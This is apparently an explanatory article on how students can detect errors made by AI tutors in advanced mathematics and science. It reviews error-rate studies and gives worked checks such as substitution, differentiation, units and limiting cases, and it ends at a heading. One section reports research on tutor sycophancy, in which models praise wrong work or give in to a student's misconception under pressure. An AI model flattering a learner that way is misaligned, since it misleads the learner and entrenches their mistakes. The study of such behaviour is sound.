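# How learners can catch errors made by AI tutors in advanced mathematics and science

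## What AI tutors are and why their errors are hard for learners to see

An AI tutor is a computer program that explains material or comments on a learner's work in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes its answers word by word. University students in mathematics, physics, statistics and engineering now ask these programs questions much as they would ask a teaching assistant. Most of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and a student new to the topic often cannot tell which.

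### From general chatbots to tutors for one course

The most common AI tutor is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT. It uses the same chatbot with extra instructions to ask guiding questions and give hints instead of handing over answers, and students can switch it off mid-conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) acknowledges that relying on these instructions results in "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations".

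Other tutors are built for a single course. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe one at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and before answering it looked up passages in materials the instructor had picked. The instructor also chose whether it explained things directly or coached students towards them. Some designers plan the teaching itself as well, as with the purpose-built tutor that *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared with a college class in a randomised trial. Course materials narrow what a tutor draws on, but the language model still writes the explanation and can get it wrong.

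Nearly all students use these tools in some form. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 95% used AI and 61% had asked it to explain concepts while preparing assessed work. *Students' love-hate relationship with AI* (Brouet, 2026) summarises a survey at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in which over 90% of the 359 respondents used AI for coursework. About three quarters of the users found it effective for explaining course material and two thirds for weekly homework problems, though mathematics students were warier. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of first-year physics majors at Virginia Tech asked AI for hints at least once a week, 58% for conceptual explanations and 50% for solutions.

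There is less evidence from more advanced courses. *Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* (Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas, 2025) reports on 17 students of abstract algebra and topology whose instructor allowed them to use Microsoft's Copilot. Several had not used it. The others mostly used it to look up and explain concepts, and some pasted in whole proofs to find a starting point or to see whether the argument seemed correct.

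Learners who ask an AI tutor to verify something are relying on it to catch errors. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) sorted 880 messages from 112 students to a mathematics tutor. Most were requests, and 22% of the requests asked the tutor to verify something. Only 2% of all the messages counted as the student evaluating anything, though students may also have checked answers on paper without mentioning it in the chat.

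### Why the learner is badly placed to judge

Learners ask questions because they lack some knowledge, and that knowledge is often what they would need to spot a mistake in the answer. For example, a student who doesn't know when a theorem applies may not notice when the tutor misapplies it.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, tested this with 97 first- and second-year physics students in Göttingen. Each student read three mechanics questions with four answers each. An early version of ChatGPT, from January 2023, wrote three of the answers to each question, all of them flawed. The researchers wrote the fourth, which was correct, and presented it as ChatGPT's too. Before rating the answers, students estimated how many points they would have earned on the question in an exam.

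On the two easier questions, students who expected a good exam mark rated the correct answer far above the flawed ones, much as physics staff did. Students who expected a poor mark rated them closer together. The hardest question asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a stirred glass of water, which most students had never studied. On that question, the gap between ratings of the correct and flawed answers barely depended on what students thought they knew. One wrong answer, which invoked buoyancy, was rated closer to the correct one than any other flawed answer in the study. The paper's abstract describes the two as equally rated, but the detailed results show that students scored the correct answer higher for accuracy, so they could tell the two apart slightly. The mark a student expects is also only a rough measure of prior knowledge, meaning what the learner already knows about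 the topic.

Working a problem independently does not always reveal a tutor's error. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power-engineering students who looked for mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. One student worked the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was unsure how to go on. A learner and a tutor can share a misconception, so their agreement does not show that the answer is right.

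Borges, Caridade and colleagues (2026), in *From ChatGPT to classroom learning*, call the general problem a "verification deficit". They asked 32 groups of first-year business students to solve an integral with AI help, using partial fractions, which the course had not yet taught. Five groups produced a correct or mostly correct solution. They interpret this as blind trust, but only 14% of the students said afterwards that they felt confident, so it seems more likely that the students were stuck and knew it. A learner can distrust an answer without knowing where the error is.

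Surveys of students can capture only the errors that students notice. In *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”*, 刘, 程 and colleagues (2026) reported a survey of 1,032 students for the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, in which 57% said they had received AI answers that were wrong or out of date.

### Subtle errors

A subtle error leaves an answer looking like a correct one. The notation, layout and tone are all in order, and only someone who works through the content would find the fault. An example of each main type:

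- Wrong final answer: the tutor sets up the integral of x sin x from 0 to π properly and reports 2π, when the value is π.
- Wrong step behind a right answer: "the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges because its terms shrink to zero". It does converge, but the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also shrink to zero, and that series grows without limit.
- Missing condition: "a continuous function on an interval always reaches a maximum", which needs the interval to be closed and bounded.
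- Misapplied concept: the tutor takes the formula for the change in pitch when a listener moves and uses it for a moving source of sound.
- Praise for wrong work: a student differentiates x^x by the power rule, gets x·x^(x−1), and the tutor replies "Exactly right".

A student could catch the incorrect integral with an answer key, but not the flawed argument about the series. An answer key is similarly limited for much of the material in advanced courses, where students are supposed to learn the reasoning.

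Real AI tutors make these types of mistakes. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found that AI feedback on statistics exams explained concepts wrongly, rejected correct answers and, on a chi-squared question, explained a different formula from the one shown. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) gave chatbots a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics and found a clear case of a misapplied concept. The English version of one question used the word "comoving", which in physics suggests Einstein's relativity, while the Italian original had no such association. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then chose the wrong option in 97% of runs, on a question that 87% of first-year physics students answer correctly. Those students would probably have caught the error, but a beginner who met a similar one on an unfamiliar topic might well take the more advanced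 concept as a sign of expertise.

Few students notice such errors unprompted. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) examined 64 pieces of AI feedback on physics problems, 13 of which contained errors, including calculation mistakes, wrong assumptions, and valid alternative solutions marked as incorrect. Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. Students who received faulty feedback rated its correctness 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 among those whose feedback was correct. The faulty group gave only nine ratings, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups, but 4.0 is still a high rating for feedback that contains errors.

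AI tutors can also praise wrong work, in which case the student supplies the error. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, distinguish it from ordinary factual error. In their test, a simulated student holds a misconception and presses the tutor to agree by using impressive jargon, citing class notes, or pleading not to hear that the answer is wrong. Both GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave in. GPT-5.2 did so more often in response to the notes and the pleading, and Claude did so to a substantial degree in response to the jargon. Merely suggesting an answer can also have an effect. In *Check My Work?* (2025), the older GPT-4.1 switched to the user's suggested answer on 6% of questions.

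When an AI tutor agrees with a learner's mistake, its answer confirms what the learner already believed, so nothing prompts them to check it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a tutor that echoes its user helps students who start with correct ideas but entrenches the mistakes of those who don't.

### Why fluent answers invite trust

Two habits of mind make these errors even harder to see. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly when it looks authoritative. The illusion of explanatory depth, a term that Borges and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Rozenblit and Keil, is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A smooth step-by-step solution encourages both, because each line seems to follow from the one before, and readers who follow it to the end feel they could have written it themselves.

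O'Brien and colleagues studied physics students who had not learned the formula for the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a source of sound or its listener moves. The students used any chatbot they liked to solve a problem about an observer moving towards a fixed source, and nearly all got it right. Most then rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. The next problem had a moving source instead, and students could use their notes but no AI. Most got it wrong, many with apparent confidence, and often they did not see why until someone explained the difference between the two cases.

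The AI made no important error here, but the students overestimated what they had learned from it. The exercise had no comparison group, so they might have overestimated their learning just as much after a human teacher's explanation. In an older experiment that Dahlkemper and colleagues cite, students who watched explanatory videos containing misconceptions were as confident that they understood the topic as students who watched accurate videos. The feeling of having understood an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it is correct.

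Good prose may add to the effect. In the Göttingen study, students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its physics highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). It is unclear which rating influenced the other, since an answer that seems right may also seem better written. But the wrong buoyancy answer matched the correct one on language, so style didn't help students tell them apart.

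Learners probably also check answers less after a tutor has been right many times in a row, in what Kasneci and Kasneci describe as a high-trust, low-verification setting. In the British survey, the share of students who named false results as a reason to use AI less fell from 51% to 35% within a year. Stephenson and Armstrong cannot say whether that reflects better tools or less vigilance, and it could easily be both.

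### Measuring whether learners notice

A learner who judges every answer from a tutor as right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake. False acceptance means taking a wrong answer to be right, and false rejection means taking a right answer to be wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the learner recognises as wrong, so it and the false acceptance rate add to 100%. The table gives the rates for three imaginary learners who each judge 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

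| Measure | Share of | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Checks with some skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | wrong answers recognised as wrong | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | wrong answers taken to be right | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | right answers taken to be wrong | 0% | 100% | 10% |

If 10 of a tutor's 100 answers are wrong, a learner who rejects every answer catches all 10 errors but learns nothing from the tutor. A learner who accepts every answer judges 90 of them correctly but catches no errors. Because a learner can catch every error, or avoid rejecting any correct answer, without any skill, the detection rate and the false rejection rate mean little on their own. A warning that made students suspicious of every answer would raise both rates, and it would look like a success in a study that reported only detection.

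Even the skilled learner in the last column rejects eight wrong answers and nine right ones, so more than half of the rejections are mistaken. This share grows as the tutor improves, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by a wider margin and even a low false rejection rate yields many false alarms.

Published figures often show how many errors learners caught but not how many correct steps they marked as wrong. In the power-engineering class, 11 of the 30 students found all three of ChatGPT's errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. That makes 50 detections out of a possible 90, or 56%. The figures in *VArsity* do not include the correct steps that these students marked as wrong, and a student who objected to every line would also have found all three errors.

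### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have come at the problem from several sides, and each kind of study can answer a different question.

- Accuracy tests of the tutors themselves measure how often errors occur and on what material, without involving learners at all.
- Analysis of a particular check, such as substituting a number into a formula, can establish which errors it would expose if a student used it.
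- Experiments with planted errors, mistakes that researchers deliberately put into a tutor's answers, give an exact detection rate because the researchers know where every mistake is.
- Studies of students judging or using AI solutions capture how people deal with errors that a model really made, though seldom why some students do better than others.
- Randomised trials of interface cues, such as a warning or a statement of doubt, can establish whether the cue itself changes overreliance, meaning how often learners follow the AI when it is wrong.
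- Evaluations of tutor designs can reveal whether a different way of building the tutor lets fewer errors reach the learner or makes them easier to see.
- Courses that teach checking can show whether students improve with practice, and with a comparison group they can also show whether the teaching was the cause.
- Unaided tests, which learners take after the AI has gone, measure what they can do on their own, and that may or may not include spotting a mistake.
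- Tests of checking skill before and after a period of AI use come closest to showing whether the skill fades, provided that a similar group without AI takes them too.

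## How often AI tutors are wrong, and on what

Commenting on a student's work is harder for an AI tutor than answering questions, because it must follow someone else's reasoning, often from a photograph, an unfinished program or a one-line explanation. Published error rates range from about one message in 700 to more than half of the replies in which a tutor should have pointed out a mistake, so a single figure for how often AI is wrong means very little.

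### Answers to questions

On carefully posed problems with one correct answer, the strongest models now make few mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed answers that leading physics benchmarks had marked wrong. They traced 63% of the cases they reviewed to faults in the benchmarks, and on two of the benchmarks the main fault was grading. The published scores had therefore considerably understated the models' ability. When an AI tutor's answer differs from the one in the back of a textbook, either could be wrong.

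Students' own questions are rarely as well posed as benchmark problems, because students leave out a condition or mix up two ideas. Benchmarks that score only the final answer also cannot show whether the reasoning is sound. There is even less evidence on university mathematics, because audits of AI tutors tend to use school mathematics, programming or introductory physics.

Models can also get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one model had failed, so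 ordinary questions of the same difficulty should produce fewer errors. Even so, a tutor that answers 97% of questions correctly has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong in a set of 20, if its errors are independent.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers in that test, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these than with text. One question asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 image questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Physics and engineering students may run into the same weakness when they paste in a circuit, graph or free-body diagram.

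In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard introductory physics tests and asked each question 100 times. The model, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, chose the right option in 76% of attempts at 20 mechanics questions and 57% of attempts at 26 questions on electricity and magnetism.

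In each subject, GPT-5.1 got eleven questions right every time. It never got three of the mechanics questions or two of the electricity questions right, and on two of those mechanics questions it picked the same wrong option in all 100 attempts. On other questions, its choices were spread over two or three options. A student who asked one of those several times would see the answers disagree and might become suspicious. Repeating a question that it consistently got wrong would only make the wrong answer look more reliable. GPT-5.2 was also consistently wrong on the "comoving" question.

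These percentages are a poor estimate of how often a student would receive a wrong explanation. Deutsch and Oca gave the model the questions as images, so it could fail by misreading a figure while having the physics right, and they did not run a typed version to separate the two causes. They also limited its answers to a single letter. This left no room for the model to write out its working, which often helps models, and no explanation to assess, so a correct letter could have rested on wrong physics. But the mechanics test dates from 1992, and its questions were probably in the models' training data, which would raise scores. Deutsch and Oca also showed engineering students a few of GPT-5.1's answers with short explanations.

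Students do paste in screenshots, though, so misread diagrams matter in practice. Beginners are well placed to catch these errors because checking a tutor's description against the diagram takes very little physics, but they can do this only if the tutor describes what it sees.

### Feedback on students' work

The lowest error rate comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When some of the students got a multiple-choice question wrong, LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted for teaching, drafted chat messages to help them. A qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it. Over seven weeks the model drafted 3,617 messages, and the teachers approved 2,691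 unchanged. They found five factual errors, or about one in every 700 messages.

Only one of the five was a mathematical error, about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. Three misdescribed the student's answer or the problem, for instance by naming an option the student had not chosen, and the fifth contained stray Chinese characters.

LearnLM's instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the right one and a description of the misconception behind the mistake, so it never had to solve the problem or diagnose the error. The instructions also required it to guide the student with short questions and not to reveal the answer, and a message such as "Could you estimate the height?" contains no claim that could be false. A general chatbot has none of this help when a university student asks it why a proof fails.

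The count also comes only from the 926 drafts that teachers changed, so it omits any errors in messages they approved unchanged. Teachers may have missed some errors, because they sometimes supervised several conversations at once. If they caught only one in five, the true total would be 25, or 0.7% of messages, which is still low. The definition of an error probably affects the count more. A third of the teachers' changes aimed to improve factual or contextual clarity, and nearly all of those drafts were counted as unclear but not wrong. In one, the model asked a student what "subtracting 0 from 20" meant in the context of a graph, and the teacher replaced this with a question about how many students were in the class.

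AI tutors can do far worse when they have to find the mistake themselves. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2027) had 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders share their screens with Gemini 2.5 Flash and talk to it while they built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for children. The model had the task description and could see the screen, but nobody told it what was wrong. Of the 603 replies where there was a mistake to address, the model missed it in 61.5% and fully identified it in 25%. It also made a central factual error in 17% of all its replies about the tasks. It once told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not.

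Several replies could concern the same uncorrected mistake, so 61.5% is a share of missed opportunities and a weaker guide to how many separate mistakes the model overlooked. The main coder had also taught the classes. In the researchers' own rehearsal, an adult with a studio microphone described one deliberate error at a time to an earlier preview of the same model, which missed the error in 15.7% of the relevant replies. The children, by contrast, answered briefly, interrupted and often just said "yes". An instructor who tries out a tutor alone at a desk may therefore get a much better impression of it than the class will.

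AI tutors make errors even when they receive the student's work as text. *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (Jacobs and Kiesler, 2025) studied nine German ninth-graders learning Python with a voice tutor built on GPT-4o, which received their code directly. Of the tutor's 416 pieces of feedback, 29% were incorrect, and it had particular trouble speaking code aloud. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure mainly shows how unreliable such tutors were until recently.

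### Right answer, wrong reasoning

Tutors find it especially hard to detect faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, give the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. The answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. A tutor that looks mainly at the result will confirm the rule. At university level, a student might apply the faulty argument that a series converges if its terms shrink to zero to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, ask the tutor whether this series converges, and be told that it does.

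Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 real answers to 15 school mathematics questions on the Eedi platform. Experts had judged that 343 of them, about 1.6%, combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning. Two questions produced 71% of these cases, because a common wrong method happened to give the right result with their numbers. In a test set of 61 such cases, a small model that the researchers trained for the task caught 57%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84%. The small model was nearly perfect at recognising wrong answers, so it seems to have learned to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning.

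They also ran a test with AI-written solutions to harder, competition-level problems. People had already marked the faulty steps in these solutions. Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. The solutions came from a model, not from students, but the drop suggests that a correct final answer can make faulty steps harder for AI models to detect beyond school arithmetic too. That would matter for models that grade proofs.

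Tutors that catch more cases of flawed reasoning behind a correct answer also criticise more sound work. Because such cases are uncommon, Gemini 3 Flash raised about four false alarms for every real detection. In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela gave Gemma 4, a model that runs on ordinary computers, a mark scheme describing the expected method. It caught 84% of the cases but wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound, or about eight false alarms per detection. Without the mark scheme, it caught just as many cases but wrongly flagged 25% of those students. A student with a correct method can therefore expect some unfounded criticism from a tutor that is strict about reasoning, and has to be ready to defend the method.

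### Tutors in everyday use

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 chatbots, which college instructors had set up by writing instructions in plain language. Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. LearnLM's error rate is per message, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But LearnLM's five errors fell in at most five of at least 467 sessions, or at most about 1%, which is roughly a tenth of the *EduWild* rate.

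The 10.1% is a rough figure for science students because only four of the 35 chatbots covered science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the five busiest supplied more than half of the conversations. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did most of the labelling. It agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 45 conversations, but it may overlook the same subtle errors that a tutor makes.

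Incorrect content was much less common than skipped steps. In 53.8% of the conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required. So an instructor who writes an error check into a tutor's instructions, such as asking students to test a formula on a simple case, can't count on the tutor to carry it out.

Other deployed tutors have been checked only by their users. In *WIP*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4o tutor for an undergraduate circuits course at Georgia Tech and asked students after each homework problem whether its feedback was useful. Of 66 responses in the first week, 91% were positive and one reported errors. Another student complained that the tutor had marked an answer wrong even though it matched the answer the tutor itself gave as correct. Like surveys, such reports can miss errors that students don't notice, and few students mentioned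 the errors in the physics feedback described earlier.

### What rare errors do to a learner's vigilance

As tutors improve, each check is less likely to find an error. The table shows this for a learner who spends three minutes checking each answer, recognises 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. Both percentages are the same as for the last learner in the earlier table.

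| Share of answers that are wrong | Checking time per wrong answer met | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 15 minutes | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 hours | 12 |
| 1 in 700 | 35 hours | 87 |

The first row is close to the physics feedback just mentioned, and the last row is close to the LearnLM trial. Few students would check for 35 hours to find one error, and it is hard to argue that they should. False alarms may do more harm, because after a dozen unfounded doubts a learner can reasonably stop acting on them. The learner also gets little practice at recognizing real errors. This argument rests on arithmetic, since none of these audits measured how learners' attention changed as they saw more correct answers.

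AI tutors make more errors on some tasks than on others, however, and a learner who knows which tasks is more likely to catch them. Three minutes checking a tutor's reading of a diagram, or its approval of the learner's own method, will probably turn up more errors than three minutes checking its statement of a standard theorem.

Frequent errors don't always make learners wary, either. The children in the Scratch study met a central factual error in about one reply in six, and they had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. Afterwards, 7 of the 23 agreed that it sometimes made mistakes or talked nonsense, while 9 agreed that its answers were always correct. The children were aged 9 to 13 and new to programming. University students may well be more sceptical, although they are also beginners when they start a new topic.

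## Checks a learner can make without knowing the answer

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Working out the square root of 1,369 by hand takes some effort, but anyone given the answer 37 can check it by multiplying 37 by itself. So a learner who cannot solve a problem can sometimes still tell whether an AI tutor has solved it. How often this works depends on the check and the kind of error.

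### Cheap checks and checks as hard as the problem

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls a check bounded when it confirms an answer with little effort, without reconstructing the work behind it. One of the paper's examples uses eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 3. Suppose a tutor gives both numbers correctly but pairs 3 with the vector (1, −1). A student who multiplies the matrix by (1, −1) gets (1, −1) back, but the tutor's answer requires (3, −3), so the pairing is wrong.

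A faster check that tests only the eigenvalues would have missed the tutor's error, which is in the eigenvector. The eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, here 4, and their product must equal its determinant, here 3. The tutor's eigenvalues, 1 and 3, meet both conditions.

Osano adds that a student who could not construct the eigenvectors could not run the multiplication check. That seems too strong, and it conflicts with an earlier passage in the paper, where students can confirm results they could never have produced. To run the check, a student has to know the definition of an eigenvector and do four multiplications. A student who has only watched a tutor find eigenvectors may not know the definition, but can learn it much faster than the method for finding them.

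Other checks are about as hard as solving the problem. Osano's example is a lake whose fish stock grows at a rate r when small and levels off at a size K. A standard model gives the largest sustainable catch as rK/4 per year, and a tutor may derive this figure with correct algebra. But at that catch the stock holds steady only at K/2, and if it falls any lower, it declines towards extinction. One bad year or a slight overestimate of r or K would be enough to cause this. Substituting the number back into the equation doesn't reveal the problem. To see it, a student has to understand the model about as well as someone who could have built it. Deciding whether a step in a proof is valid takes a similar level of understanding.

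The table sets out nine common checks. The times are rough estimates for a first- or second-year exercise.

| Check | Cost | What the learner needs to know | Errors it exposes | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a number | A minute or two | Arithmetic | Dropped terms, wrong coefficients | Errors that vanish at that number, missing solutions |
| Reverse the operation | A few minutes | The reverse procedure, such as differentiation | Almost any slip in the result | Missing constants, a wrongly set-up problem |
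| Units | Under a minute | The unit of each quantity | Missing quantities, wrong powers | Wrong numerical factors, most wrong signs |
| Special and limiting cases | A few minutes | How the system behaves in a simple case | Wrong signs, wrong dependence on a quantity | Factors that make no difference in the cases tried |
| Counterexample | Seconds to hours | Definitions and a stock of examples | False general claims, missing conditions | Faulty proofs of true claims |
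| Computer algebra | A few minutes | How to enter the problem | Slips in algebra and calculus | A wrongly set-up problem |
| Textbook | A few minutes | The name of the topic, the notation | Misstated definitions, theorems and formulas | A correct formula applied to the wrong case |
| Attempt the problem first | As long as the problem | Enough to solve it | Steps that differ from the learner's own | Misconceptions the learner shares |
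| Ask the AI again | Under a minute | Nothing in particular | Errors that vary between tries | Errors that recur every time |

### Substituting numbers and reversing the operation

Suppose a student asks a tutor to integrate (x+4)/(x(x+2)²). The usual method, partial fractions, splits the expression into simpler ones:

(x+4)/(x(x+2)²) = 1/x − 1/(x+2) − 1/(x+2)²

The pieces integrate separately, which gives ln|x| − ln|x+2| + 1/(x+2) + C.

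A common mistake when splitting (x + 4)/(x(x + 2)²) into partial fractions is to leave out the 1/(x + 2) term and write 1/x − 1/(x + 2)². A student can test the split by putting x = 1 into both expressions. The original fraction gives 5/9 and the split gives 1 − 1/9 = 8/9, so the split is wrong. The correct split, 1/x − 1/(x + 2) − 1/(x + 2)², gives 1 − 1/3 − 1/9 = 5/9. The student doesn't need to know any partial fractions for this, because two equal expressions must agree at every number where both are defined.

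A learner can test a partial fraction decomposition by substituting a number for x on both sides, though a match at one value is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Suppose the tutor writes (x+4)/(x(x+2)²) = 1/x − 1/(x+2) − 1/(x+2)². Substituting x = 1 is easy but a poor test, because every power of 1 is 1. If the tutor had written 1/x² in place of 1/x, both sides would still equal 5/9 at x = 1, but at x = 2 they would be 3/16 and −1/16. When the denominators are correct and only the numerators are in doubt, agreement at three different values of x proves the decomposition is correct. Multiplying both sides by x(x+2)² leaves polynomials of degree at most two, and two different polynomials of that kind can agree at no more than two points.

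Now suppose the split is correct but the tutor gets the last sign of the integral wrong and writes ln|x| − ln|x+2| − 1/(x+2) + C. Testing the split at particular numbers won't reveal the mistake, because it comes afterwards. The student can find it by differentiating the final answer. The derivative is 1/x − 1/(x+2) + 1/(x+2)², which is 7/9 at x = 1, while the original integrand is 5/9 there.

A student can check an AI's integral by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. This tests every earlier step at once, and differentiation follows fixed rules that students usually learn before integration. The business students in the study by Borges and colleagues had not yet covered partial fractions in their course, but they could have checked an AI's integral this way if they knew how to differentiate it. Students can also check a factorisation by multiplying it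 out, or a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation and its starting conditions.

Differentiating still misses some errors. It can't show that the constant C is missing, because the derivative of a constant is zero. It also can't show that someone has used a correct integral wrongly. For example, a tutor asked for the area from x = −1 to x = 1 might put both limits into the correct formula and report about −1.77, but the expression being integrated goes to infinity at x = 0, and the integral has no finite value.

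Checking each solution also cannot show that the list is complete. A tutor that solves x³ = 4x by dividing both sides by x finds 2 and −2, which both satisfy the equation, but misses 0. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which describes software for checking AI mathematics, notes that substitution by design cannot reveal missed solutions. To check that none are missing, a learner has to count or bound the solutions, for example by noting that a cubic equation can have up to three.

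The student should also substitute the answer into the original problem, not into an equation the tutor derived along the way. *Think Again or Think Longer* (2026), which lists checks a model can run on its own answers, notes that substitution typically catches answers that satisfy an intermediate equation but not the final question. For example, squaring both sides of √(x+2) = x gives x² = x + 2, which has the solutions 2 and −1, but −1 does not satisfy the original equation.

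Both checks test only the result, so they miss faulty working that leads to a correct answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists ways this happens in AI solutions, including two errors that cancel. In one example, a problem asks for the sum of two numbers. The correct numbers are 9 and 20, but the wrong numbers 7 and 22 give the same sum. A student learning the method would have to check each number separately.

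### Units, special cases and limits

Two masses, m1 and m2, hang from a string over a pulley that is a solid disc of mass M. If the string doesn't slip and the axle has no friction, the masses accelerate at

a = (m1 − m2)g/(m1 + m2 + M/2)

where g is the acceleration of free fall. The pulley appears in the formula because the masses have to set it spinning, and a solid disc resists this as though half its mass were moving along with the string. Suppose a tutor writes M where M/2 should be.

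| Check | Correct formula | Formula with M |
|---|---|---|
| Units | m/s² | m/s² |
| Equal masses | 0 | 0 |
| Pulley with no mass | (m1 − m2)g/(m1 + m2) | (m1 − m2)g/(m1 + m2) |
| Extremely heavy pulley | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Extremely heavy m1 | Approaches g | Approaches g |
| Masses of 3 and 2 kg, pulley of 2 kg | 1.63 m/s² | 1.40 m/s² |

The answer passes every easy check but is about 14% too low. The checks don't expose the error because in each one the pulley's mass is zero, negligible or overwhelming, or the numerator is zero, so halving M changes nothing. An acceleration of 1.40 m/s² looks as plausible as the correct 1.63 m/s², and a student with a stopwatch would struggle to tell them apart, since falling one metre takes 1.20 seconds at the wrong acceleration and 1.11 seconds at the right one.

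The same checks would have exposed other errors in this formula. If the tutor had put the disc's moment of inertia, MR²/2, in the denominator, it would have been adding kilograms to kilograms times square metres. If it had written m1 + m2 − M/2 there, the units would have matched, but the formula would have predicted that the heavier mass accelerates upwards when the pulley is heavy enough.

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes matching units as necessary but not sufficient for a valid equation, because pure numbers have no units. Its example for evaluating an equation is the period of a pendulum, 2π√(l/g), where l is the length of the string. With any other positive number in place of 2π, the formula would still have the right units, and it would still predict that longer pendulums swing more slowly and that the mass makes no difference.

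They also show how a physical argument can sometimes determine such a factor. Light from a point source spreads over a sphere, so the formula for its intensity must include 4π. A similar argument works for the pulley. If all its mass were in the rim, it would all move at the speed of the string, and the formula would contain the full M. In a solid disc, much of the mass lies closer to the axle and moves more slowly, so the term must be smaller than M. This argument rules out the tutor's formula without any calculation, but few students who need help with the problem would think of it.

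A check by energy conservation can miss an error if the student reuses part of the tutor's solution. After the masses have moved one metre, gravity has supplied 9.8 joules. With the tutor's acceleration and the correct moment of inertia, the masses and pulley have only 8.4 joules of kinetic energy, which exposes the error. But a student who takes the moment of inertia from the tutor's solution will use MR², get exactly 9.8 joules, and conclude that the solution is right. For any check to work, the student's expectation has to come from somewhere other than the answer being tested, a requirement that Hofmann and colleagues also set for judging an equation.

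Choosing a useful case to check takes some judgement. For an object sliding down a slope, setting the angle to 27° gives a number that the student can't compare with anything. At 90° the slope is a vertical wall and nothing presses the object against it, so the acceleration has to be g. When Hofmann and colleagues asked 31 physicists at their university how difficult such checks were for students, on a scale from 0 to 1, limiting cases averaged 0.51 and units 0.30. A units check is mostly a fixed routine, but nobody can prescribe in advance which limit will be revealing.

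When the tutor writes code for a simulation, a student can compare its output with a case that has an exact solution. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) suggests simulating a projectile without air resistance before adding it. It also suggests checking units, rough size and conservation laws. The student can do all of this without reading the code. The projectile test would not reveal a factor-of-two error in the air resistance, because it runs with air resistance switched off.

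### Counterexamples and proofs

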